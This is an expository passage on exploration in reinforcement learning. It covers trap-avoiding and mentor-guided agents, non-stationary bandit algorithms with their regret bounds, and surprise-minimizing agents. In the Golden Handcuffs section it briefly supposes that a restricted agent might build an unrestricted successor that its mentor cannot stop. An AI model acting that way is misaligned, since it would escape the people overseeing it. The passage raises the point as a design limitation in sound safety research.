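The guarantee does not include a rate of convergence, and it does not mean that a single run eventually becomes free of mistakes. Leike and colleagues describe a world in which a better route might open at any later time and checking it takes two steps. The agent keeps checking forever and loses some reward each time, although the probability of a check at any given step falls towards zero.

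In multi-agent problems, it is hard even to ensure that the list includes the true environment, because that environment contains other agents that are also learning. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a list large enough to include it and showed that agents using Thompson sampling come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also proves that Thompson sampling converges to a Nash equilibrium in unknown games.

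Sublinear regret needs further conditions. The environment must be recoverable. This means that an agent that behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then optimally can get almost as much reward from then on as one that behaved optimally throughout, with the difference vanishing as t grows. The discount weights must be positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than t. Discounting by a constant factor meets the conditions on the weights and horizon but makes recoverability very strict. With a factor of 0.99, 99% of the weight always lies in the next 459 steps, so an agent has no more time to recover from a late mistake than from an early one. With weights such as e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows over time, so the agent has longer to recover from later mistakes.

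Exploration of this kind can also lose far more reward than it gains. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0.99, one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses the 0.99 arm and loses a total of 1 over 100 rounds, compared with always choosing the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one and loses about 50.

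### Why endless exploration ends in a trap

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current situation. In the feared world, every policy gets 0 forever once the agent has departed, so the agent counts as optimal. As Leike and colleagues acknowledge, their guarantee gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, and an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore them in case they contain something valuable.

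Cohen, Catt and Hutter turned this observation into a theorem. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1. Then, for any event E, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either cause E or reach a point after which E is no longer accessible to it. If E is the agent's destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has usually lost much of its power to act.

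The first step of the proof is to show that an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out a plan infinitely often if it has endless opportunities to do so. Suppose it carries out some such plan only n − 1 times. Now imagine another computable environment that is identical to the real one until the plan's nth execution and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent never reaches the nth execution, so its history is the same in both environments. In the imagined one, it would fall short of the best possible value at every new opportunity to carry out the plan, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there.

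If each attempt at a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving 500 separate attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Its chance of surviving infinitely many attempts is zero.

This argument covers strong asymptotic optimality, where the shortfall shrinks to zero with probability 1 in a single run. A slightly weaker version covers agents whose average shortfall shrinks to zero. Cohen and colleagues say the conclusion applies, whether or not the environment contains a heaven, to Thompson sampling and to BayesExp and Inq, two designs that explore when they expect to gain information.

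The theorem puts no limit on when the disaster happens, so it may come long after any practical lifetime. It also concerns agents that must do well in every computable environment. If a designer rules out worlds in which the hundredth jump off a cliff leads to paradise, the agent has no need to jump a hundred times. But the agent then depends on its prior, as AIXI does.

### When refusing to experiment is reasonable

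Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's tendency to stop exploring is reasonable given their theorem. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out.

In the two-world example, whether refusing to depart is sensible depends on where the belief p = 0.8 came from. If the agent has seen what happened to others who departed, it is right to conform, since departing is worth 0.2 and conforming 0.3. If the belief comes only from the prior, the same calculation keeps the agent following an arbitrary policy. The two cases can't be distinguished from the agent's own rewards.

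A cleverer exploration rule cannot remove the dilemma either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever (heaven) and the other to low reward forever (hell). The agent has no information about which is which before it chooses. If the two actions swap roles in a second possible world, any rule for the first choice leads to hell with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two worlds. If heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and hell gives 0, the agent's expected regret in that world is at least T/2 after T steps.

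A learner can do better only with an extra assumption, such as that it can recover from every error, that it knows in advance which actions are safe, or that it can ask for help.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never experiments on its own. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes it lets a mentor act and learns from the result. The probability of letting the mentor act depends on how much information Mentee expects to gain by watching. Its initial beliefs have finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and this probability falls to zero. In the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's.

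Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. The other learners explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe in general, because it can still cause a disaster by taking an action it wrongly believes is best.

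Safety requires a stricter standard than a low average error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so its total risk has to approach zero, not just its risk per step. The paper proves that, in general, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in problems without catastrophes, both the total regret and the rate of asking can approach zero. The proof assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

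The 2025 paper extends this approach to agents that also pursue reward, in worlds with infinitely many states and no resets. Its bound on regret relative to the mentor grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, halving the bound on average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10.

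*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a fear like the one the dogmatic prior creates to make an agent safer. The agent is a version of AIXI that considers rewards as low as −L possible, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. It assigns some probability to worlds that behave normally until some new event happens and then give a reward of −L forever. If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of such a world is enough to bring the agent's expected value down to −1, at which point it hands control to a mentor. If a program of K bits can recognise an event, and L is at least 2^(K+C) for some constant C, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does. The L required doubles with each extra bit of complexity.

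The agent also hands over control at random, so that it can discover good strategies the mentors know. At step t it does so with probability t^(−1/3), for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps at a time. It does about as well as the best mentor, or better, at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. However, the mentors' share of control falls toward zero only slowly. With γ = 0.99, they are still in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and about 4% around step 10¹².

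Like AIXI, this agent is not computable. It might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor may be unable to stop it. Because the agent treats all new events alike, it avoids beneficial ones as well as harmful ones. It may never achieve results that require more skill than any mentor has.

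## A learner whose best option changes once

Most guarantees for bandit algorithms assume that reward probabilities never change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) gives a radio looking for an empty channel and a website choosing news stories as two examples where this assumption fails. A channel that was busy an hour ago may now be free, and yesterday's most popular story may attract few readers today.

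A learner may notice when the arm it is playing gets worse, because its rewards fall, but its rewards don't change when an arm it isn't playing gets better. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm B gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. A learner that plays A gets 0.5 both before and after the change. It can discover the improvement only by playing B, and each time it plays B before the change, it gets 0 instead of 0.5.

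In such problems researchers usually measure dynamic regret, which compares the learner with whichever arm is best in each round:

R(T) = Σ (μₜ\* − μₜ(aₜ))

Here μₜ\* is the highest mean reward in round t and μₜ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the arm the learner chose. A single fixed arm would be too weak a benchmark. If B improves halfway through 10,000 rounds, always playing A and always playing B both earn 5,000, while switching from A to B when B improves earns 7,500.

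### The least that one change can cost

*Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) uses these two arms to show that no learner can guarantee a regret below √T/4. With T = 10,000, the rounds can be divided into 100 blocks of 100. If B never improves, a learner that plays it at least 50 times on average has a regret of at least 25. A learner that plays B fewer than 50 times on average in that case must have some block in which it plays B fewer than 0.5 times on average, so it skips B for that whole block with probability above 1/2.

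Now suppose B improves at the start of that block. The learner has seen the same rewards as before, so it still skips B with probability above 1/2, and when it does, it loses 0.5 × 100 = 50. Its expected loss is again at least 25. The rewards contain no noise, so the difficulty comes entirely from seeing only the chosen arm's reward. A learner that saw both rewards in every round would notice the change at once, and its regret would not grow with T.

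Garivier and Moulines prove, under mild conditions, that a learner's regret over T rounds in some changing world is at least a constant times T divided by its regret in the unchanging one. UCB's regret grows logarithmically in an unchanging world with a fixed gap between the arms, so in some changing world its regret is at least on the order of T/log T.

### Belief inertia

A learner can also respond too slowly to a change even when its rewards reflect it. In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, three arms had success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third arm's rate rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB found the improvement quickly because it had played the third arm so rarely that the arm's bonus was still large. After the fall, UCB took a very long time to return to the first arm, although it kept playing the third arm and receiving lower rewards. If an arm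 has given 2,000 rewards with a mean of 0.9, it takes 8,000 more with a mean of 0.4 to bring the average down to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remained.

Mendelson and Tadmor base a method of proof on this belief inertia. For each of several standard algorithms, they construct an environment with one change and no noise in which the algorithm's records lead it to choose badly.

Explore-then-commit is the easiest strategy to defeat. While the learner tries each of K arms m times, the last arm gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. Once the learner commits to the last arm, the first arm gives 1 and all others give 0. The learner gets nothing for the rest of the run, so its total regret over T rounds is T − m. Since m can't exceed T/K, the regret is at least (1 − 1/K)T, which is half the available reward when there are two arms. Exploring for longer doesn't help, because the change comes whenever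 exploration ends.

The epsilon-greedy rule never stops testing its arms, yet it also has linear regret. In another example with arms A and B, B improves halfway through 10,000 rounds and ε is 0.1. The learner picks an arm at random in 10% of rounds, so it tries B about 250 times in the first half, and each trial adds a 0 to B's record. After the change, each trial adds a 1. As in the earlier example of belief inertia, B's average can't reach A's 0.5 until its record has as many ones as zeros, which takes about 250 more trials. At the same rate of exploration, those trials take about 5,000 rounds, which are all that remain.

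With a larger ε, the learner collects ones faster after the change, but it also collects more zeros before it. For any ε, the number of exploratory trials of B has the same probability distribution in both halves. So with probability at least 1/2, the learner makes no more exploratory trials of B in the second half than in the first, and it still ranks A above B at the end of the run.

The regret has three main parts. Let N be the number of rounds in each half. Exploring before the change costs εN/4, because the learner picks B with probability ε/2 and loses 0.5 each time. Exploring after the change costs another εN/4, this time from random picks of A. The remaining rounds after the change cost at least (1 − ε)N/4, because the learner wrongly prefers A for at least half of them on average. The sum is

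N(1 + ε)/4

For N = 5,000, this is about 1,250 when ε is close to 0, 1,375 when ε is 0.1 and 2,500 when ε is 1. Mendelson and Tadmor extend the argument to any number of arms and prove that, for every ε, some world with one change causes a regret of at least T/8.

UCB is harder to trap because its bonus is larger for arms it has played less. Suppose two arms both pay 0 for the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds. UCB alternates between them, so each has 500 zeros and the same bonus of 0.192. Then one arm starts to pay 1 and the other 0.2. The scores are tied, so the learner picks the arm that pays 0.2 with probability 1/2. If it does, that arm's average rises slightly faster than its bonus shrinks, so its score moves above the other arm's and stays there. The learner plays this arm for the remaining 9,000 rounds and loses 0.8 in each. Since this happens with probability 1/2, the expected regret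 is 3,600.

The bonus in this calculation depends on T, which the learner knows in advance. If the bonus instead grows with the current round, as in the usual version of UCB, the learner returns to the better arm, but in this example only around round 100,000. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that the worst-case regret of both versions is more than 0.3(1 − 1/K)T once T exceeds 32K ln T. These worlds are worst cases, each designed for one algorithm and run length. A change at another time or of another size may do much less harm.

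### Forgetting old data

The natural remedy for belief inertia is to give old observations less weight. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, weights a reward from k rounds ago by a factor such as 0.99^k when it computes an arm's average. Garivier and Moulines introduced sliding-window UCB, which uses only the last τ rounds. In both methods, the bonus of a neglected arm grows as its data lose weight or leave the window, so the learner has to try the arm again.

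For sliding-window UCB, they bound the expected number of times the learner plays an arm that isn't the best. Leaving out smaller terms, the bound is of the order of

(T/τ) · (log τ)/Δ² + τ · Υ

where Δ is the smallest gap between that arm and the best one, and Υ is the number of changes. The first term is the price of forgetting. The learner has to gather the evidence against a bad arm again in every window, and there are T/τ windows. The second is the price of remembering, since outdated data can mislead the learner for up to τ rounds after each change.

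A window proportional to √(T log T / Υ) balances the two terms. With 10,000 rounds and one change, the formula that Garivier and Moulines recommend gives a window of about 600 rounds. For fixed gaps, the regret is then of the order of √(ΥT log T), close to the lower bound of order √T for any learner. But to set this window, the designer has to know roughly how many changes to expect. If changes occur at a steady rate, the best window stops growing with T and the bound on regret grows linearly with T.

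Rewards may also drift gradually. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total amount of change instead of the number of changes. From each round to the next, they take the largest movement in any arm's mean reward, and the sum of these movements may not exceed a variation budget V. The best achievable worst-case regret is then of the order of

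(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

apart from a factor logarithmic in the number of arms.

Dividing the run into batches of L rounds, with K and V fixed, shows where the exponent 2/3 comes from. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm is better than the others by 1/√L. This gap is too small for the learner to identify the good arm reliably within L rounds, so the learner loses about L × 1/√L = √L per batch. Nothing it learns carries over to the next batch. The loss over T/L batches is therefore about T/√L, which is greater when the batches are shorter. But each new batch uses 1/√L of the variation budget, so the total variation, T/L^(3/2), has to stay below V. The shortest batches that satisfy this are about T^(2/3) rounds long, and the regret is then also about T^(2/3).

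The number of changes in this construction grows like T^(1/3), which explains why drift causes more regret than a fixed number of changes. Besbes and colleagues describe a second trade-off for the learner, between remembering and forgetting. Using more past data reduces the random error in an estimate but may bias it towards conditions that no longer hold. Their method, Rexp3, discards all past data at regular intervals. Within each interval it runs Exp3, an algorithm that picks arms at random in proportion to weights, raises an arm's weight when the arm yields a reward, and always leaves every arm some chance of selection. In simulations with V = 3, the regret of Rexp3 grew roughly like T^0.70, close to the predicted exponent.

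### Two traps for every window

When there are many small changes, drift explains regret of order T^(2/3). Mendelson and Tadmor prove that sliding-window UCB can have regret of this order even with at most one change, whatever its window length. Their proof uses two environments, one where short windows lead to high regret and another where long windows do.

In the first world, the rewards never change. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.2, the other always gives 0, and the window is 600 rounds. The better arm has the higher score only when the worse arm's bonus is small enough, which requires about 99 plays of the worse arm in the last 600 rounds. Those plays keep dropping out of the window, so the learner has to keep replacing them. It spends about a sixth of its time on the worse arm, for a regret of about 330 over 10,000 rounds. UCB with a full memory would need only about 310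 plays of the worse arm over the same period, for a regret of 62.

A longer window reduces this waste, but the adversary can respond by choosing a smaller gap, which is harder to detect. With the most damaging gap for each window, the regret falls only in proportion to

T · √(K log τ / τ)

The second world is a version of the trap for UCB. Every arm gives a reward of 0 for a while, then one arm gives 1 and the others give a moderate amount. If the learner picks one of the moderate arms first, it keeps playing that arm at least until the old zeros begin to leave the window. If the window is long enough for this trap to work, the learner therefore loses at least τ/42 in reward.

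The first kind of regret falls as the window grows and the second rises, and they balance when τ is around T^(2/3). Mendelson and Tadmor conclude that for every window the worst-case regret is at least

(1/20) · min{T, (K ln T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)}

The sliding window causes this weakness, not the change itself, because another algorithm does better on the same problem. EXP3.S, a version of Exp3 that never lets an arm's weight fall too far behind the rest, has regret of order at most √(KT ln(KT)) in every world with one change.

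The result concerns long-run growth, and it matters less in practice than the difference in exponents suggests. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is only about 61. It exceeds the guarantee that Garivier and Moulines quote for EXP3.S only after more than a trillion rounds. In their simulations, sliding-window UCB did better than EXP3.S.

The result is also compatible with their √T bound, which applies when the gaps between arms stay fixed as T grows. That bound contains 1/Δ², so it is weak when gaps are small, and Mendelson and Tadmor choose the gap to suit the window. With the window that Garivier and Moulines recommend for one change, the worst case over all gaps grows at least like T^(3/4), which is faster than T^(2/3).

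### How much checking to pay for

An improvement can be invisible, so a learner must decide how much reward to give up looking for one that may never come. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) analyzes this trade-off in a simple family of noiseless worlds. There are A arms. One, the incumbent, always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other n = A − 1, the challengers, start by giving 1/2 − g. In one world nothing changes. In each of the others, a single challenger rises to 1/2 + g at some round and stays there. The learner is told all this but not which world it is in.

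Let r be the expected regret that the designer is willing to accept in the unchanging world. Zhang proves that the lowest achievable worst-case regret after one hidden improvement is, up to constant factors,

min{ gT, g√(nT) + g²nT/(r + gn) }

The first expression, gT, is roughly what the learner loses if it never checks and a challenger improves near the start. The term g√(nT) is a minimum loss that remains however much the learner checks. The last term is the loss from detecting the change late, which falls as the designer allows more regret for checks.

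With a gap of g = 0.5, two arms and T = 10,000, the worlds are the same as those with arms A and B. Ignoring constants, the formula gives these values:

| Regret allowed if nothing changes (r) | Worst-case regret after one hidden improvement |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 5,000 |
| 5 | about 500 |
| 50 | about 100 |

A simple policy achieves these figures. Until the learner has seen an improvement, it plays a random challenger with probability p in each round and the incumbent otherwise. Once a challenger yields 1/2 + g, the learner stays with it. An allowance of 5 allows ten checks that lose 0.5 each, so p is 0.001. The learner then takes about 1,000 rounds on average to find the improvement and loses 0.5 in each, for a total of about 500. With an allowance of 50, it makes 100 checks and finds the improvement after about 100 rounds, losing 50 from the checks and about 50 from the delay. Checking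 twice as often would halve the loss from the delay but double the loss from the checks, raising the total to about 125, so an allowance above 50 brings no further gain.

The table gives this policy's guarantees, and the matching lower bound is looser. For r = 5, Zhang's inequality shows only that every learner must lose at least about 57 in some changing world. A cleverer schedule might so lose somewhat less than 500, but the two regrets would still depend on each other in the same way.

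The lower bound follows from counting the rounds between checks. With an allowance of r, the learner can make only r/g checks of the challengers. It can't see an arm improve between two checks of that arm, so it behaves exactly as it would if nothing had changed. If there are few checks, some of the intervals between them must be long, and when an arm improves early in a long interval, the learner loses g in every round until the next check.

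This rules out a learner that is excellent both with and without a change. When the gap and the number of arms are fixed, a learner with polylogarithmic regret, which grows no faster than some power of log T, can make only polylogarithmically many checks. The average time between checks is then T divided by a power of log T, and so is the regret after a badly timed improvement. For large T this is far more than √T. With an allowance of ln T, for example, r is about 14 over a million rounds, and the formula gives a regret of about 18,000 under change. An allowance of 500 would reduce that to about 1,000.

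The learners that do best in a fixed world, with regret close to the Lai–Robbins bound, can therefore lose a lot of reward when an option improves without their noticing. Zhang credits the basic inverse relationship to Garivier and Moulines, whose theorem covers noisy rewards, and adds a proof for rewards without noise and a policy that matches it. That policy relies on knowing the family of worlds, so it isn't a general algorithm. Zhang also shows that the same trade-off holds if the improvement is temporary.

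A learner loses less reward to checking if its designer reliably knows how much rewards can change. Suppose rewards have no noise and the designer knows that the variation budget, which Zhang calls B, is 0.1, so no arm's reward can move by more than 0.1 over the whole run. The learner can try every arm once and drop any arm that is more than 0.2 behind the best, since it can never catch up. Each check of a remaining arm then loses at most 0.4 in reward. For B up to 1, the best worst-case regret with A arms and T rounds is of the order of A + B√(AT). With two arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 16 when B is 0.1 and about 143 when B is 1. But if the designer's figure for B is too low, the learner may permanently drop an arm that later becomes the best.

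### Detecting a change

A learner with a sliding window discards old data even when nothing has changed. An alternative is to keep all data until there is evidence of a change, then start again. In *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2018), Liu, Lee and Shroff combine UCB with a change detector for each arm. One of their detectors uses the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954 to monitor a sequence of measurements.

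The detector first averages M rewards from the arm to get a baseline û. For each later reward y, it updates two running totals:

g⁺ ← max(0, g⁺ + y − û − ε)

g⁻ ← max(0, g⁻ + û − y − ε)

Here ε is a small tolerance, unrelated to the ε in epsilon-greedy. If the arm's mean hasn't changed, both totals tend to drift back to zero. g⁺ grows if the mean rises, and g⁻ grows if it falls. When either total reaches a threshold h, the detector raises an alarm and the learner discards its data for that arm.

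Suppose the baseline is 0.5, the tolerance is 0.1 and the threshold is 10. If the arm's success rate rises to 0.8, each trial adds 0.2 to g⁺ on average, so the alarm comes after about 50 trials. Doubling the threshold would double this delay, but the bound on the number of false alarms falls exponentially as the threshold rises. A modest increase in delay can therefore prevent most false alarms.

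A bandit learner has trouble supplying the detectors with data because only one of them gets a new reward each round. Liu and colleagues therefore make the learner pick an arm at random in a fraction α of rounds. With two arms and α = 0.02, a neglected arm gets one forced trial every 100 rounds, so the 50 trials in the example take 5,000 rounds. With α = 0.1 they take 1,000, but the learner then picks at random in 10% of rounds. A learner with detectors still needs these forced trials, but it can use all its data while the rewards aren't changing.

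With the best α and h, regret is on the order of √(TΥ log(T/Υ)) for fixed gaps. The proof assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that changes are far enough apart, and that every change is larger than a known minimum. The designer also needs to know the number of changes to choose α and h well.

Liu and colleagues tested their methods on click records for news articles on Yahoo's front page. They fitted each learner's regret to a curve of the form at^b + c, so b = 1 means linear growth. With five articles, b was 0.69 for UCB with CUSUM and 1 for discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB and Rexp3. With 100 articles, b for the CUSUM version rose to 0.85, probably at least partly because each detector had fewer trials. The researchers used prior knowledge of the data to set the detectors, so a designer without it might see smaller gains.

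### Checks without knowing how often the world changes

Auer and colleagues introduced AdSwitch in 2018 for two arms and later extended it to more. It was the first algorithm to achieve near-optimal regret without being given the number of changes. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022) explain how it works in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*. AdSwitch keeps a set of good arms that might still be the best and plays them in turn. When the data show that an arm is very unlikely to be the best, it moves that arm to a set of bad arms, which it rechecks from time to time. If a check reveals a change, AdSwitch discards all its estimates and treats every arm as good again.

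The difficulty is to decide how long each check should last. A large improvement shows up within a few trials, while a small one takes many but also costs less if the learner misses it for a while. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues schedule checks of many lengths in their own version, ArmSwitch. In every round, for each bad arm and each size d = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the algorithm schedules a check of about 1/d² trials with probability

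d · √(s/(KT))

where s is the number of times the algorithm has started afresh, counting the initial start. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and s = 1, it schedules a check of four trials about once every 280 rounds, and one of 64 trials about once every 1,130 rounds. After each restart s goes up, so the algorithm checks more often in a world that has already changed several times.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also count changes differently. AdSwitch restarts after any detectable change in rewards, even a slight improvement in a bad arm. ArmSwitch tests only whether the best arm is no longer the best. Its regret is of order √(KT(S + 1)), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of times the best arm changes. If many inferior arms fluctuate but the same arm stays best, S is zero. The bound is still about √(KT) in that case, not logarithmic, which is consistent with Zhang's trade-off.

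*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) extends this approach beyond bandits with a procedure called MASTER. MASTER takes an algorithm that works well in a nearly stationary world, such as one based on UCB, and runs it at several time scales. If the results indicate that the world has changed, MASTER restarts. Because it treats the algorithm as a black box, it also applies to problems with many states. Its regret has the optimal order without any information about how much the world changes.

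That guarantee may matter little in practice. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, 2024) proves that MASTER's test for change never triggers in runs of practical length, so MASTER behaves much like a procedure that restarts at random times. Its regret bound also exceeds the worst possible regret unless T is unreasonably large. In simulated bandits with abrupt changes, learners that restarted when a dedicated change detector raised an alarm consistently did better than both MASTER and learners that restarted at random.

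## Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise and agents rewarded for seeking it

In a changing world, an agent has to notice changes to keep its reward high. A designer can also base the reward on change itself, so that some agents earn more when their surroundings stay familiar and others earn more when they don't.

Information theory defines the surprise of an event with probability p as −log p. With natural logarithms, a certain event has a surprise of 0 and an event with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. The two rewards differ only in sign:

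r_avoid = log p(s′)

r_seek = −log p(s′)

Here s′ is the next state, and p is the agent's estimate of how likely each state is, based on the states it has visited so far in the current episode.

Suppose an agent lives in a corridor with two cells and estimates, for each cell separately, how often it is occupied. It has spent eight of its first ten steps in the left cell, so its estimates are 0.8 for the left cell and 0.2 for the right. If it stays on the left, it observes the left cell occupied and the right cell empty, each of which had an estimated probability of 0.8. If it moves to the right, it observes the opposite, and each probability is 0.2. The surprise-avoiding agent's reward is the log-probability of what it observes, which is 2 ln 0.8 = −0.45 for staying and 2 ln 0.2 = −3.22 for moving. The surprise-seeking agent's reward is the negative of this, so it gets 0.45 for staying and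 3.22 for moving.

Each step also changes the estimate. After 90 more steps on the left, the estimate for that cell is 0.98, and the surprise-avoiding agent loses only 0.04 per step by staying there. The surprise-seeking agent does best in the long run by dividing its time equally between the cells, which gives it a reward of about 1.39 per step. When the estimate is accurate, the average surprise equals the entropy of the states the agent visits, so the surprise-avoiding agent is rewarded for low entropy and the surprise-seeking agent for high entropy.

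### Avoiding surprise in an unstable world

In *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for avoiding surprise and gave them no task reward. They argued that in many realistic environments, disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing, so the agent needs skill to keep its surroundings familiar.

In Tetris, blocks fall and pile up, completed rows disappear, and the player loses when the pile gets too high. If a cell has been full in only 5% of steps so far, an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise gets a penalty of 3.0 for finding it full and 0.05 for finding it empty. The agent therefore does best by keeping the pile low, which it can do only by completing rows. After training, it played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Agents trained with two methods that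 reward novelty built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse over time.

Agents trained with the SMiRL reward also learned to dodge fireballs in the game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while humanoids rewarded for seeking novelty jumped off. These results are averages over 6 training runs for the games and 12 for the humanoid.

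An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise may still need to explore. In one environment, enemies pursue the agent, and it can escape only by finding doors whose positions change in each episode. Searching for the doors takes the agent through unfamiliar states, but the room behind them is much more predictable. An agent trained with only SMiRL's reward for avoiding surprise did not explore enough to reach that room. With an added bonus for rarely visited states, the agent learned to accept more surprise early in the episode in return for less later. The two rewards can work together because the bonus measures novelty against all earlier training, while SMiRL measures surprise against the current episode only.

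Berseth and colleagues measured instability by comparing the entropy that different agents reach. In Tetris, a novelty-seeking agent scored 1.5 above a random agent on their scale, and SMiRL scored 11.9 below it. The sum is −10.4, which means there is much disorder to remove and little to add. In the Atari game Berzerk, the novelty-seeking agent scored 17.2 above the random agent and SMiRL scored 2.9 below it, for a sum of 14.3. They expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games, because an agent in a stable environment can keep its surprise low without learning anything useful.

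### Butterflies and a maze

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) built two simple environments in which rewarding surprise and penalizing it have opposite effects. In Butterflies, the agent can catch butterflies that move at random. In Maze, only the agent moves, and there is a single goal. Each environment has a version with 10 × 10 cells and one with 32 × 32. The researchers used the task reward only to score the agents, which never received it. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

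The surprise-avoiding agent caught butterflies but stood still in the maze. A caught butterfly disappears, which makes the map more predictable. Suppose the agent estimates that each of 100 cells has a 1% chance of containing the one remaining butterfly. Its surprise is then 5.6 if it sees the butterfly in any cell and 1.0 if it sees an empty map, and the second number falls further as the map stays empty. Catching the butterfly therefore lowers its surprise by at least 4.6 per step for the rest of the episode. In the maze, the agent's own movement is the only source of surprise, so it does best by not moving.

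The surprise-seeking agent explored the maze and reached the goal. In Butterflies it avoided catching anything, because free butterflies keep the map changing.

### Letting a bandit choose the sign

Hugessen and colleagues then let a two-armed bandit choose the sign of the reward at the start of each episode. The bandit uses the UCB rule, so it mostly picks the sign with the better record but keeps testing the other. Since it can't use the task reward, its feedback after an episode is

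f = |(H − H_rand) / H_rand|

where H is the entropy of the agent's estimate at the end of the episode and H_rand is the average for an agent that acts at random. A random agent doesn't respond to what it sees, so a large difference in either direction suggests that the trained agent controls its surroundings.

Suppose a random agent in a maze reaches an entropy of 20. If avoiding surprise lowers this to 18, the feedback is 0.1, and if seeking surprise raises it to 30, the feedback is 0.5. The bandit then mostly chooses to seek surprise.

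| Environment | Avoiding surprise | Seeking surprise | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Stands still | Reaches the goal | Seeks surprise and reaches the goal |
| Butterflies, large map | Catches butterflies | Avoids them | Avoids surprise and catches more than half |
| Butterflies, small map | Catches most butterflies | Avoids them | Seeks surprise, so it avoids them |
| Tetris | Survives consistently | Does poorly | Avoids surprise and survives consistently |
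| Atari Freeway | Scores zero | Scores well | Scores slightly better than seeking alone |

The weakness of the feedback formula is that it measures how much the agent changes the entropy, which need not match what a designer wants. On the small Butterflies map, even a random agent catches most of the butterflies, so catching them all changes the entropy no more than avoiding them does. When the researchers filled the large map with butterflies, the adaptive agent again learned to avoid them. At medium and low densities it switched between catching and avoiding them, and it settled on catching them only at very low density.

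The adaptive agent had mixed results in five simplified Atari games that the researchers had not designed for this purpose. In Freeway it did about as well as an agent trained on the task reward, and in Breakout it came close. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, even the agent trained on the task reward had about the same entropy as a random agent, so entropy gave little guidance about how to play.

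The bandit also gives every past episode equal weight, although the agent's skill under each sign changes as it trains, and the bandit's rewards change with it. Belief inertia could therefore delay a useful switch from one sign to the other.

### The dark room problem

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that living things perceive, act and evolve in ways that minimise a quantity called free energy. Free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of an organism's sensations, so keeping it low also keeps surprise low. Critics object that such an organism should look for a dark, silent room and stay there. It would then resemble the agent that stands still in the maze, whereas real animals play and explore.

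*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation. Thornton, an information theorist, poses a dilemma for the principle that organisms act to reduce surprise. If organisms measure surprise by how often each raw sensation occurs, the dark room is the best place to be. But if they can interpret their sensations in any way, almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation, and the principle becomes true by definition.

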